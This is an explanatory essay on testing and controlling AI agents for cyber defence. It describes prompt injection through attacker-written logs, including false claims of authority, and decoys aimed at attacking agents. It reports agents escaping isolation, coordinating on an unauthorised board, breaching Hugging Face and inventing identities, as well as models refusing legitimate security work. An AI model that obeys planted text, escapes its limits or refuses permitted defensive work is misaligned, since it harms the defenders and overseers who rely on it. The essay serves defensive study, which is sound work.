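Other tests give very different scores, partly because their tasks are easier or harder. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false positives in a set of 135 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues note that each alert came with the relevant recording of network traffic, whereas their own agents had to find the evidence themselves. GPT-5 is also a stronger model, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference in scores came from having to search for evidence.

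*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested the search more directly. It staged eight attacks on a fictional company and asked AI agents 589 questions whose answers lay somewhere in 57 tables of the company's logs. An agent earned one point for a right answer and part of a point for finding an intermediate clue. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, about twice the score of the older GPT-4o.

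Incident response begins after the stage these tests cover, once an attacker has taken over a machine. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten cloud machines and gave 23 models a copy of each disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to work out what had happened and plan the repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for finding the problems and 65.7% for planning the repairs. These averages cover only nine machines, because the model refused on safety grounds to work on the tenth. No model found and fixed every problem on any of the ten machines.

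Only 30 to 40% of the attackers' actions had set off alerts. The models followed those alerts well but seldom searched the rest of the disk for other traces of the intruder. Their repair plans were often incomplete. A typical plan shut down the malicious program but didn't replace the stolen passwords, which would let the attacker get back in. Newer models usually did better, but Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% on planning, down from its predecessor's 50.7%. A defender who has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume that the next will be at least as good.

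Wang and colleagues used three of the AI models they tested to grade the answers. The graders evidently didn't decide the ranking by favouring their own answers, since one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished near the bottom. But if the graders and the tested models share a blind spot, the scores won't show it.

A replay also doesn't respond to the agent's actions. The recorded attacker carries on even if the agent would have disconnected the machine, and the recording can't show whether employees would have complained.

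### Simulated networks

A simulated network can react to what the agent does. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates a network in which an AI attacker starts with a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs and emails, disconnect computers, block websites or reset accounts. Some of the text it reads has been planted to mislead it.

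Four models each faced 40 of these incidents. Whenever they acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of its runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Sonnet's caution also meant that it took no containment action in 37.5% of its runs, even though every run contained a real attack.

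These percentages count runs with at least one mistake, so they may make the models look less accurate than they are. The models averaged a little over four wrong actions for every ten right ones. If that ratio holds across all the actions, about 70% were right, and acting would prevent more loss than it caused as long as a wrong action caused less than about 2.3 times the loss that a right one prevented.

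OpenSec also shows how a test can reward the wrong thing. Barnes gave a point for each correct containment action, deducted half a point for each wrong one up to a limit, and deducted nothing for letting the attack continue. DeepSeek 3.2 earned the highest total score despite acting wrongly in 65% of its runs, and Barnes warns against using the total to decide whether a model is ready for use.

With only 40 runs, Sonnet's 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The simulated attacker always moves through the same stages, but real attackers may not. During development, Barnes found that models were less willing to take containment actions when the simulated evidence looked artificial, so a crude simulation could make an agent seem more restrained than it would be on a real network. Simulated users who never forget a password or log in from an airport could have the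 same effect, because they give the agent few chances to mistake an employee for an attacker.

Simulation is attractive because the designer knows the true state of the network. In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), researchers scored defensive agents by the number of machines the attacker actually controlled at each moment. They note that nobody has this count on a live network, where parts of the system are out of view and the adversary interferes with the evidence. Contests offer a similar advantage because the organisers score each team automatically. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant gap between attacking and defending agents in a contest that required defenders to keep their services running.

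In principle, a simulation could also train defensive agents by trial and error, much as Wei and colleagues improved their attacking agent. Barnes made a first attempt with a small model, which still took a wrong containment action in 70% of runs after training. The result shows that a clear score is not enough by itself, but one small experiment doesn't show that the approach fails.

### Tests on a live network

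A defender can also run an agent alongside human analysts without letting it act. The agent reads the same alerts and records what it would have done. This tests it on real users, real software and the quirks of the real network, without the risk that a mistake will break something.

Comparing an agent's decisions with an analyst's is good at finding disagreements. If the analyst confirms an attack that the agent would have dismissed, the defender has found a miss. But if both dismiss the alert, nobody looks further, and an intruder who fooled both is recorded as a case where they agreed. The defender also can't learn what the agent's proposed actions would have done. For example, if the agent proposes disabling an account, the defender may not discover that payroll depends on it until the account is disabled.

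Staged attacks can fill part of the gap. If penetration testers break in without warning the agent, the defender knows about each intrusion and can count how many the agent catches. But staged attacks are expensive, and the testers can try only the methods they think of. An agent that catches all of 20 staged intrusions could still be missing up to 14% of such intrusions, at the same 95% confidence.

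The last method is limited release, in which the agent may act on only a few machines or take only one kind of action. The defender then sees real consequences, including complaints from the people it cuts off. Rare errors are still hard to find, since an error that occurs once in 1,000 actions has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 200. If one wrong action in 1,000 causes a disaster, the defender would have to watch about 3,000 *wrong* actions to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. A limited release keeps most mistakes small, so it can be worthwhile even when the defender learns little from it.

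### The UK government's trial

*When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which the British government tested frontier models on its own public code. The government said it did this because tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs jointly with a government department, held weekly sessions in which teams from nine organisations used AI to search the code for flaws. Over a month they identified 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time.

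Some of the flaws were serious. One let an outsider run commands on a government project's automated system by posting a specially written comment on a code-sharing site. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Human experts did much of the checking. One team used six AI stages in sequence, each challenging the one before, but a team member still read every line of the result and dealt with the false positives. The government concluded that agents suggest possible flaws far faster than people can confirm them. It also found that the structure around a model mattered more than the choice of model, as Tsegai and colleagues found for alerts.

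The trial is good evidence that AI can already do useful defensive work on real systems at low cost. It is less informative about the second premise, because the teams worked on one of the few defensive tasks where someone can check the answer. A suspected flaw stays in the code while an expert examines it, and the expert can often confirm it by testing it. The trial did not involve live alerts or containment, and it could not measure what the models missed, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. The organisations also already knew about some of the 407 flaws and had guarded against them.

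### What experts make of the evidence

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a June 2026 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, says that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, or for tracking how its abilities change. It adds that generative AI comes without clear guarantees about its behaviour, so users have to think of its output in terms of probabilities.

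The Academies judge that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. Their main reason is that AI can compress an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit, into fewer and faster steps, whereas a defender has to confirm alerts, coordinate several teams and avoid breaking things. This supports the wider claim more than the second premise, since the report describes the lack of good measures as a problem for everyone. The report is a rapid expert consultation that states it contains no formal findings, so it is best read as the informed opinion of its contributors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57% of experts surveyed by the think tank IST said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, although more than eight in ten also thought it very likely to improve every kind of defensive work they were asked about.

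*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of a model's attacking skill are a poor guide to the harm it will do, because practical obstacles may keep attackers from using that skill. The lack of a reliable measure mostly hurts governments, AI companies and defenders trying to predict attacks. Criminals don't need an accepted benchmark, because they can check directly whether, for example, a password works.

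### Whether defenders have the better data

Defenders can argue that they have far better material for testing than attackers do. They own the network and hold years of its records. They also know which accounts belong to administrators and when maintenance is due, and Tsegai and colleagues think such information would resolve some of the alerts that remain ambiguous. Defenders can replay the same hour of recorded activity many times, while an attacker who keeps trying on a live network risks being locked out. The Academies expect defenders to gain a lasting advantage from this view of their own systems if they invest enough in using it.

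Logs record events without marking which of them were attacks, so people have to label them. If analysts missed an intruder last year, that intruder's activity appears in the records as normal, and an agent could get full marks for missing the same intruder again. Tsegai and colleagues largely avoided this because they knew what the attacker in their recording had done, but most organisations have only a handful of intrusions that they understand so well. Records from other organisations come from different networks and are often too sensitive to share. The British government began its trial with public code partly because it could give that code to AI companies with little further review. Few organisations could do the same with their employees' emails and login histories.

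The reply is therefore much stronger for false alarms than for missed intrusions. Ordinary records contain vast numbers of harmless events, so a defender can learn fairly easily how often an agent would have cut off an innocent user, which is the harmful mistake behind the first premise. Those records reveal little about how often it would overlook an intruder. It is therefore easier to test how often an agent wrongly disconnects laptops than how often an agent that closes alerts misses attacks, even though closing an alert changes nothing on the network.

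## Predictability: the same behaviour every time, including under attack

A test shows only how an agent behaved during the test. The third premise is that a defender needs the agent to keep behaving that way, whereas an attacker can benefit when it doesn't.

Three properties are easy to confuse. Average success is the share of cases an agent gets right. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer when it meets the same case again. Robustness to an adversary is how well its performance holds up when someone tries to make it fail. An ordinary accuracy test measures average success but may not reveal consistency or robustness.

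### The same arithmetic for both sides

Suppose a defender's agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it handles 20 cases without an error is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Suppose an attacker's agent works only 10% of the time. It has the same 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success. The defender's agent would have to be right about 99.4% of the time to have an 88% chance of getting all 20 cases right.

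The comparison is fair only where the defender needs all 20 cases to be right, as when removing an intruder. If the intruder has left 20 ways back in, closing 19 of them achieves little. Many of the repair plans in SecRespond failed in this way because they left stolen passwords in use. Changes to shared servers are similar, because the harm from one bad change can outweigh the benefit of 19 good ones.

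Much defensive work tolerates more errors, and 90% reliability may be enough for it. A single correct response can stop an intruder who sets off 20 alerts, so in this case the defender, like an attacker, needs to succeed only once. An agent that searches code for flaws is useful for each flaw it finds, even if it misses others. A person who reads an agent's draft report can correct it.

### Consistency between runs

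An agent that is right 90% of the time might always fail on the same tenth of cases, such as alerts about contractors' accounts, or it might fail at random. A defender who knows it fails on contractors' alerts can send those to a person. If the failures are random, the defender can't tell which alerts to send, but can run the agent three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the errors are independent. An attacker doesn't need a majority, because they can use whichever run worked.

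Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did general research tasks and simulated customer service for an airline, with five runs of each task. If an agent succeeded in a fraction *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency score for that task was

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four.

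Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instruction. Newer models gave confidence levels that better matched their average accuracy. On the research tasks, however, they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones, which a defender's agent must do to pass doubtful cases to a person.

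Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. None of their tasks involved security, and the customer service test had only 26 tasks. An agent that is nearly always right is also consistent, because it nearly always gives the same answer. Inconsistency is therefore the biggest problem for agents that are good but not yet excellent, which describes most of the defensive agents tested so far.

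Consistency has a drawback when there is an adversary. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, an attacker who discovers it can keep exploiting it.

### Evidence that the attacker wrote

A defensive agent has to read material that attackers control, including phishing emails, malicious files and some of the text in a network's logs, such as the web addresses attackers request and the usernames they try. An AI model receives this evidence as text, just as it receives its instructions, so an attacker can plant text that the model treats as an instruction. This technique is called prompt injection. The defender's own monitoring software delivers the planted text to a security agent, whereas someone attacking an office assistant must first find a way to get the text in front of it.

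Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They planted misleading text in made-up log entries of attacks, then asked the model to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with no protection, and 11.8% with the strongest of three simple protections.

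The results behind these averages varied widely. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to classify an attack as harmless, but text that falsely claimed a superior's authority did 68% of the time without protection. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of planted text spoiled 96% of them, usually because the model omitted or downplayed the attack, and it still spoiled 38% under the strongest protection.

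That result complicates Chismon's advice to start with low-risk uses such as summaries. Most accidental mistakes in a summary involve unimportant details, but an attacker who manipulates the agent will choose a mistake that hides the intrusion.

### How often it works on recent models

Newer models resist much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. An attempt succeeded only if the planted text made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, conceal it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the agent's conversation beforehand, so a single attempt by a real attacker would probably succeed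 less often.

Real attackers can also try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and a hundred attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for newer models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most demanding test so far in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack each model in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

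| Model attacked | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 150 / 320 | 95% / 99% | Kurakin and colleagues |

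The tests used different scenarios and attackers, so the table can't rank all five models. It does show that repetition helps attackers, though less than the simple formula for repeated attempts implies. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had been independent, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one success about 99% of the time, not 63%. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others.

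Robustness also depends on who is attacking. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when the attackers ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, but only 87% of attacks when they ran on Argon itself. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. A defender's agent can therefore become less safe when attackers get better AI, even if the agent itself doesn't change.

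The best evidence that AI can already resist attacks reliably comes from Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the true attack success rate could be up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, which is still very low.

None of these tests used an agent in a live security team. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its models, and they asked for harmless actions, which give a model fewer signs of an attack. Their attackers also got a score after every attempt, whereas an intruder who plants text in a log seldom learns how the agent read it, beyond seeing that they still have access.

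Models built for security work aren't necessarily more robust than general ones. In *CT0* (2026), a model specialised for cybersecurity took the action requested in planted text in 14 of 89 cases, compared with 7 for a small general model. The numbers are small and the difference could be close to zero, but they give no reason to expect that security training protects a model against planted text.

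### Refusals of legitimate work

An AI model can also fail defenders by refusing to help. Developers train models to refuse requests that would assist an attack, but defenders have to ask about malware and exploits too. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) points out that attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so it is hard to draw a boundary that stops attackers without obstructing legitimate work. This makes the model harder for defenders to predict, because a small change of wording can decide whether it answers.

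*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The refusal rate also depended on the task. It was 43.8% for hardening systems, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs.

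Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and tried the refused and answered requests again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers make them falsely. Part of the fall may be chance, since an inconsistent model would answer some refused requests on a second try anyway.

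The refusal rates are probably too high. A program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, and in a sample of 200 replies it counted 50% as refusals where human readers counted 35%. It also counted vague or generic help as a refusal. Some requests also called for caution from any model, such as a student's request for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

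When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it, but an agent handling an incident may stop or wrongly report the job as finished. If an agent has an independent 12.2% chance of refusing each step of a five-step investigation, it has about a 48% chance of refusing at least one.

Newer models still refuse some legitimate security work. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 refused two or three of five legitimate security tests. Responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, met refusals while handling a real intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI can make Astra more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A security team's work often resembles an attacker's, and if OpenAI flagged the team, Astra might refuse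 requests it had previously accepted.

Models also refuse attackers, as intended. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can get round refusals more easily than defenders can, by choosing a model that wasn't trained to refuse or by training the refusals out. Defenders inside an organisation often have to use the model it has approved.

### When the model changes

Test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, whether they measure refusals or skill. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A team that had built its incident procedures around Sonnet 4.6 might find that some steps no longer work with Sonnet 5.

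Relying on old findings can also lead defenders to test for the wrong attacks. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a program that used earlier research to predict how their model would respond to planted text. It predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time against an unprotected model classifying log entries, but they never succeeded. A defender who tested only blunt commands would have concluded that the model was safe and missed the false claims of authority that did work.

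Repeating the 500-hour check of 3,000 alerts for four new versions a year would occupy about one employee full-time. Providers also do some testing. OpenAI checks that Astra resists the methods people used to defeat earlier models' safeguards, but it can't check each customer's network and procedures.

The defender could keep the old version for as long as the provider offers it, but would then miss improvements such as the fall in successful injections from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. With an open model, the defender can keep running the same copy for years. But open models are currently among the easiest to mislead. The three that Kurakin and colleagues tested resisted only 1 to 5% of attacks within 150 attempts.

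### Human analysts are inconsistent too

Defenders have never had perfectly predictable analysts. An analyst who is right 99% of the time and reads an alert every ten minutes has a 38% chance of making at least one mistake in an eight-hour shift, even without getting tired. People also disagree about much simpler questions than whether an alert is real. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, three researchers who had helped design the study independently judged whether 200 replies were refusals, without the pressure of an attack. Their agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

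Defenders can therefore test an agent fairly by giving it and the analysts the same cases, including some that an adversary has tampered with, and comparing their mistakes. It would be unreasonable to demand that the agent get every case right before they use it.

Even if the agent makes no more mistakes than the analysts, its mistakes may be easier to exploit. Analysts differ in experience and habits, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, whereas copies of a model are likely to fall for the same trick. An attacker can also rent the model and practise on it in private, which they can't do with another organisation's analysts. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so an attacker may not need to know which model the defender uses.

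### Fixed checks around the model

A defender can make the whole system more predictable than the model inside it. Suppose an agent can propose disconnecting a computer, but an ordinary program carries this out only if the computer isn't on a protected list and the agent has disconnected fewer than five others that day. Those limits hold no matter what the agent has read. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a more general method from Microsoft, called FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent so that planted instructions can't trigger certain actions.

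Fixed steps can improve accuracy too. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, general models searching for flaws produced 10 to 50% false positives. The figure stayed below 20% in a system where the model did the reasoning but a fixed procedure made the final classification.

This protects well against wild actions, but less well against missed attacks. A program can easily block an agent from disconnecting the login server, but it can't easily stop the agent from overlooking an intruder, because doing nothing is usually correct. Pandey and Bhujang's strongest protection limited the model to a few fixed answers, yet false claims of authority still made it classify 33% of attacks as harmless. They suggest that a system should accept a recommendation to do nothing only when a program can check the evidence for it. Security systems also can't separate trusted from untrusted information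 too strictly, because an agent that ignored everything an attacker had written would have little left to investigate.

### Misleading the attacker's agent

Attack agents also have to read text, and defenders can write some of the text on their own networks. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, so anyone who touches it is suspect. A defender can plant a false password in the same way and raise an alarm when someone uses it. Unlike most alerts, this one would have a high chance of being real.

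Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested false passwords on small AI agents in a laboratory. In two early runs, the agent ignored every false password because a real one was exposed. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model. With the real password exposed, the agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. With the leak closed, it failed in all 20. With the leak closed and a false password in its place, it again failed in all 20, and in 19 of them it used the false password and lost its access. In this experiment, the ordinary hardening step of closing the leak prevented the thefts, and the false password added only a fast, reliable alarm.

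The alarm was less reliable when defenders used AI too. In a later experiment, an agent with legitimate access and a working password used the false one instead, and the system cut it off. An employee would probably have used the password they were given. As organisations deploy more agents of their own, the use of a decoy will become weaker evidence of an attack. Ghifiardi's system blocked the user for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from such a mistake.

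More elaborate decoys can waste an attacker's time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that sends suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application, where even a working exploit does no harm. This false success weakens the attacker's usual advantage of knowing at once whether an attack worked. The paper also cites evidence that agents keep acting on traps after saying they have recognised them.

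But attackers can adapt. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attack agent recognised 97% of a set of honeypots when its instructions described the signs to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Several early decoys also relied on planting instructions for the attacking agent to follow, and developers are training models to resist such instructions. Any improvement that protects a defender's agent from planted text will also protect an attacker's agent running on the same model. Criminals who rely on cheap open models, as some of those behind the recent British attacks did, are probably still among the easiest to fool.

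## Control: deciding which actions an AI may take alone

An agent can pass its tests and resist manipulation but still do something its owner never meant to allow. The fourth premise is that a defender must keep an agent within its authority and answer for what it does.

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) advises security teams to decide separately for each kind of action and record the decisions in a table. Zeltser's *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). For example, an agent might have the authority to disable any account but need a person's approval each time.

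### What control consists of

The strongest control is to withhold a permission, because an agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, tells IT-Online that an agent will probably obey a written instruction not to disable an administrator's account without approval. But if the matter is important, the agent's own account shouldn't be able to disable it unless the software enforces that approval. Security agents are harder to restrict than most, since an agent that may isolate any infected machine needs some power over every machine. A defender can limit how many actions the agent takes each day and withdraw its wider powers when an incident ends.

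Zeltser sets out five levels of autonomy for an AI agent. At the lowest level, a person does the work. At the second, the AI drafts and a person acts. At the third, the AI acts after a person approves. At the fourth, the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions. At the highest, the AI acts alone and a person audits the results. One agent can have different levels for different tasks. For example, it might read mailboxes on its own but wait for approval before deleting a message.

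Records let a defender find out what happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording which agent acted, who owns it, what permissions it had at that moment, why the system allowed the action and what the agent had read beforehand. A program separate from the model should decide whether to allow each action and record the decision, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own reasoning. The record of what the agent read is especially useful in security work, because it may be the only way to find any planted text that misled the agent.

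Defenders can often make an action reversible by choosing a milder version of it. Zeltser's example is an agent that disables unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. Shutdown is difficult to arrange. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, gives the example of an operator who orders an AI to stop and sees a confirmation, while a second agent to which the first had delegated work keeps issuing changes. Switching off a defensive agent also leaves the network less protected. An attacker who can make the agent misbehave may be able to get it switched off, so the security team needs another way to do the agent's work.

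The last component is a named person who answers for the result. Zeltser recommends recording the person's job title as well as their name, so the duty passes to a successor.

### Why being right is not enough

Control can make an agent worth using even if it doesn't make the agent more accurate. In the earlier example, rare $10 million disasters raised the average cost of a wrong action to about $11,000, so the agent had to be 52% sure before acting. If limits on its permissions cap the cost of the worst mistake at $100,000, the average falls to about $1,100, and the agent can act when it is only 10% sure. If the limits hold, the defender also no longer has to watch thousands of wrong actions to learn how bad the worst one could be.

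An agent can also correctly detect an intrusion and still be wrong to act on it. If an infected computer is controlling a chemical process, disconnecting it could be worse than leaving it alone for an hour. Slankamenac argues that an organisation's leaders have to say which processes nobody may interrupt and which can tolerate an agent acting immediately. Better intrusion detection wouldn't settle this, because it is a choice about whose work matters most.

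The people whose work stops will also want someone to explain why. As Chismon puts it in Martin's report, "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone", but it can shout at its own staff. This helps explain why he thinks a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

The conclusion is too strong if "each action" means every time an action is taken. Firewalls have blocked traffic automatically for years, as Slankamenac notes, and security teams have long used software that carries out a fixed response to a particular alert. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* explains that traditional automation carries out actions that people approved in advance, whereas an agent weighs the situation and chooses among several permitted responses. A person therefore has more to consider when approving an agent than when approving a fixed rule, but they can still do this in advance by deciding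 which responses the agent may choose from and on which machines.

### Agents that left their scope

In May 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers both attacks on AI agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised the guidance, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It advises organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. They should start with small trials on clearly defined tasks, give the agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, and never allow it unrestricted access to critical systems. They should not deploy an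 agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain.

The summary also advises organisations to consider whether they need AI at all, or whether they could simplify the process or automate it in a less risky way. A security team might, for example, use an ordinary program to block addresses on a trusted blocklist and keep the agent for cases that need interpretation.

Two months later, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of many agents, which it had tried to isolate from one another and from the internet. According to Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, the task it gave them was impossible. The agents used weaknesses in shared infrastructure to get around the restrictions, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

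METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, Infosecurity Magazine reports. About 700 of the agents then took part in the attack. They shared stolen login details, moved between systems and uploaded malicious files. Some acknowledged in their messages that the conduct was harmful or out of scope but continued.

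Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. AI models also refused some requests from the responders at Hugging Face, who were dealing with agents from a test in which some safeguards were disabled or ineffective. A team that plans to use AI during an incident should therefore check in advance that its model will do the work, and have another one ready.

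This test shows that an agent can describe a limit correctly and still break it, so asking an agent about its limits is a poor way to check that it will respect them. The test was unusual, and some of its tasks encouraged the agents to look for another route, so it doesn't measure how often a security agent would exceed its authority in normal use.

AISI had a smaller incident in the same month and caught it faster. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Eurasia Review notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access,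 that the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and that AISI found no resulting harm.

Agents have also exceeded their authority on tasks unrelated to hacking. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government website and opened files that weren't public. This happened on 18 June, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, didn't hear about it until 10 September. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company said that such cases had minimal impact, but that several had occurred in regular use rather than in tests.

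The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after AISI had reported its incident. Under the advice, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs because, as DIGIT notes, the possible harm grows with autonomy. It should then work out what could go wrong with the agent's instructions, tools and network connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the organisation shouldn't rely only on safeguards inside the model, because these can fail or be bypassed.

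Much of the August advice covers what to do once an agent has gone too far. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* lists three measures: run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what it can reach; make its activity easy for outsiders to trace to its owner; and keep the ability to "pull the plug" immediately. Traceability would have helped Hugging Face if the agents had been unable to remove the identifying marks. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to hiring "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should log and monitor agents as part of their security operations.

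Records alone don't stop anything. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

### Rating the risk of an action

The May and August advice applies to all kinds of agents. Chismon's post adds a framework for security teams deciding which defensive actions they can safely automate. Martin lists its five criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In Global Security Mag, Donald McFarlane, a board member of the company Xcape, appears to describe the same five criteria as scope, potency, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability.

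In plain terms, reach is how many people or systems an action affects, and impact is how strongly it affects them. Criticality is how much depends on the affected systems. Predictability is how confidently the defender can predict the effects, and reversibility is how quickly and completely someone can undo them. The table rates five common actions on these criteria. The ratings are illustrative and not the NCSC's own.

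| Action | Reach | Impact | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert | One alert | No direct effect on systems | Low | Moderate | Easy, if the analyst can see the original | Agent |
| Isolate one laptop | One person | Stops most of that person's work | Usually low | High | Minutes | Agent, within limits |
| Block an internet address | Possibly everyone | Cuts off one or more services | Varies | Moderate | Minutes, once someone notices | Agent if nobody needs the address, otherwise a person |
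| Disable an administrator's account | Everything that relies on the account | Severe | High | Low | Minutes, if another administrator is available | A person |
| Change a firewall in front of a hospital or factory | A whole site | Severe | Very high | Low | Minutes for the rule, but some harm may be permanent | A person, with the site's agreement |

ITPro reports that the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a human and don't affect a system directly. Writing a summary is one such action, so the agent can do it without approval. But nobody should close an alert based on a summary alone, because text planted by an attacker can make the summary misleading.

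Isolating a laptop is more drastic for its user but easier to judge. The effects are well understood and limited to one person, who will usually call if the isolation was a mistake. A protected list can exempt the few laptops that matter more, such as one a hospital uses to monitor patients.

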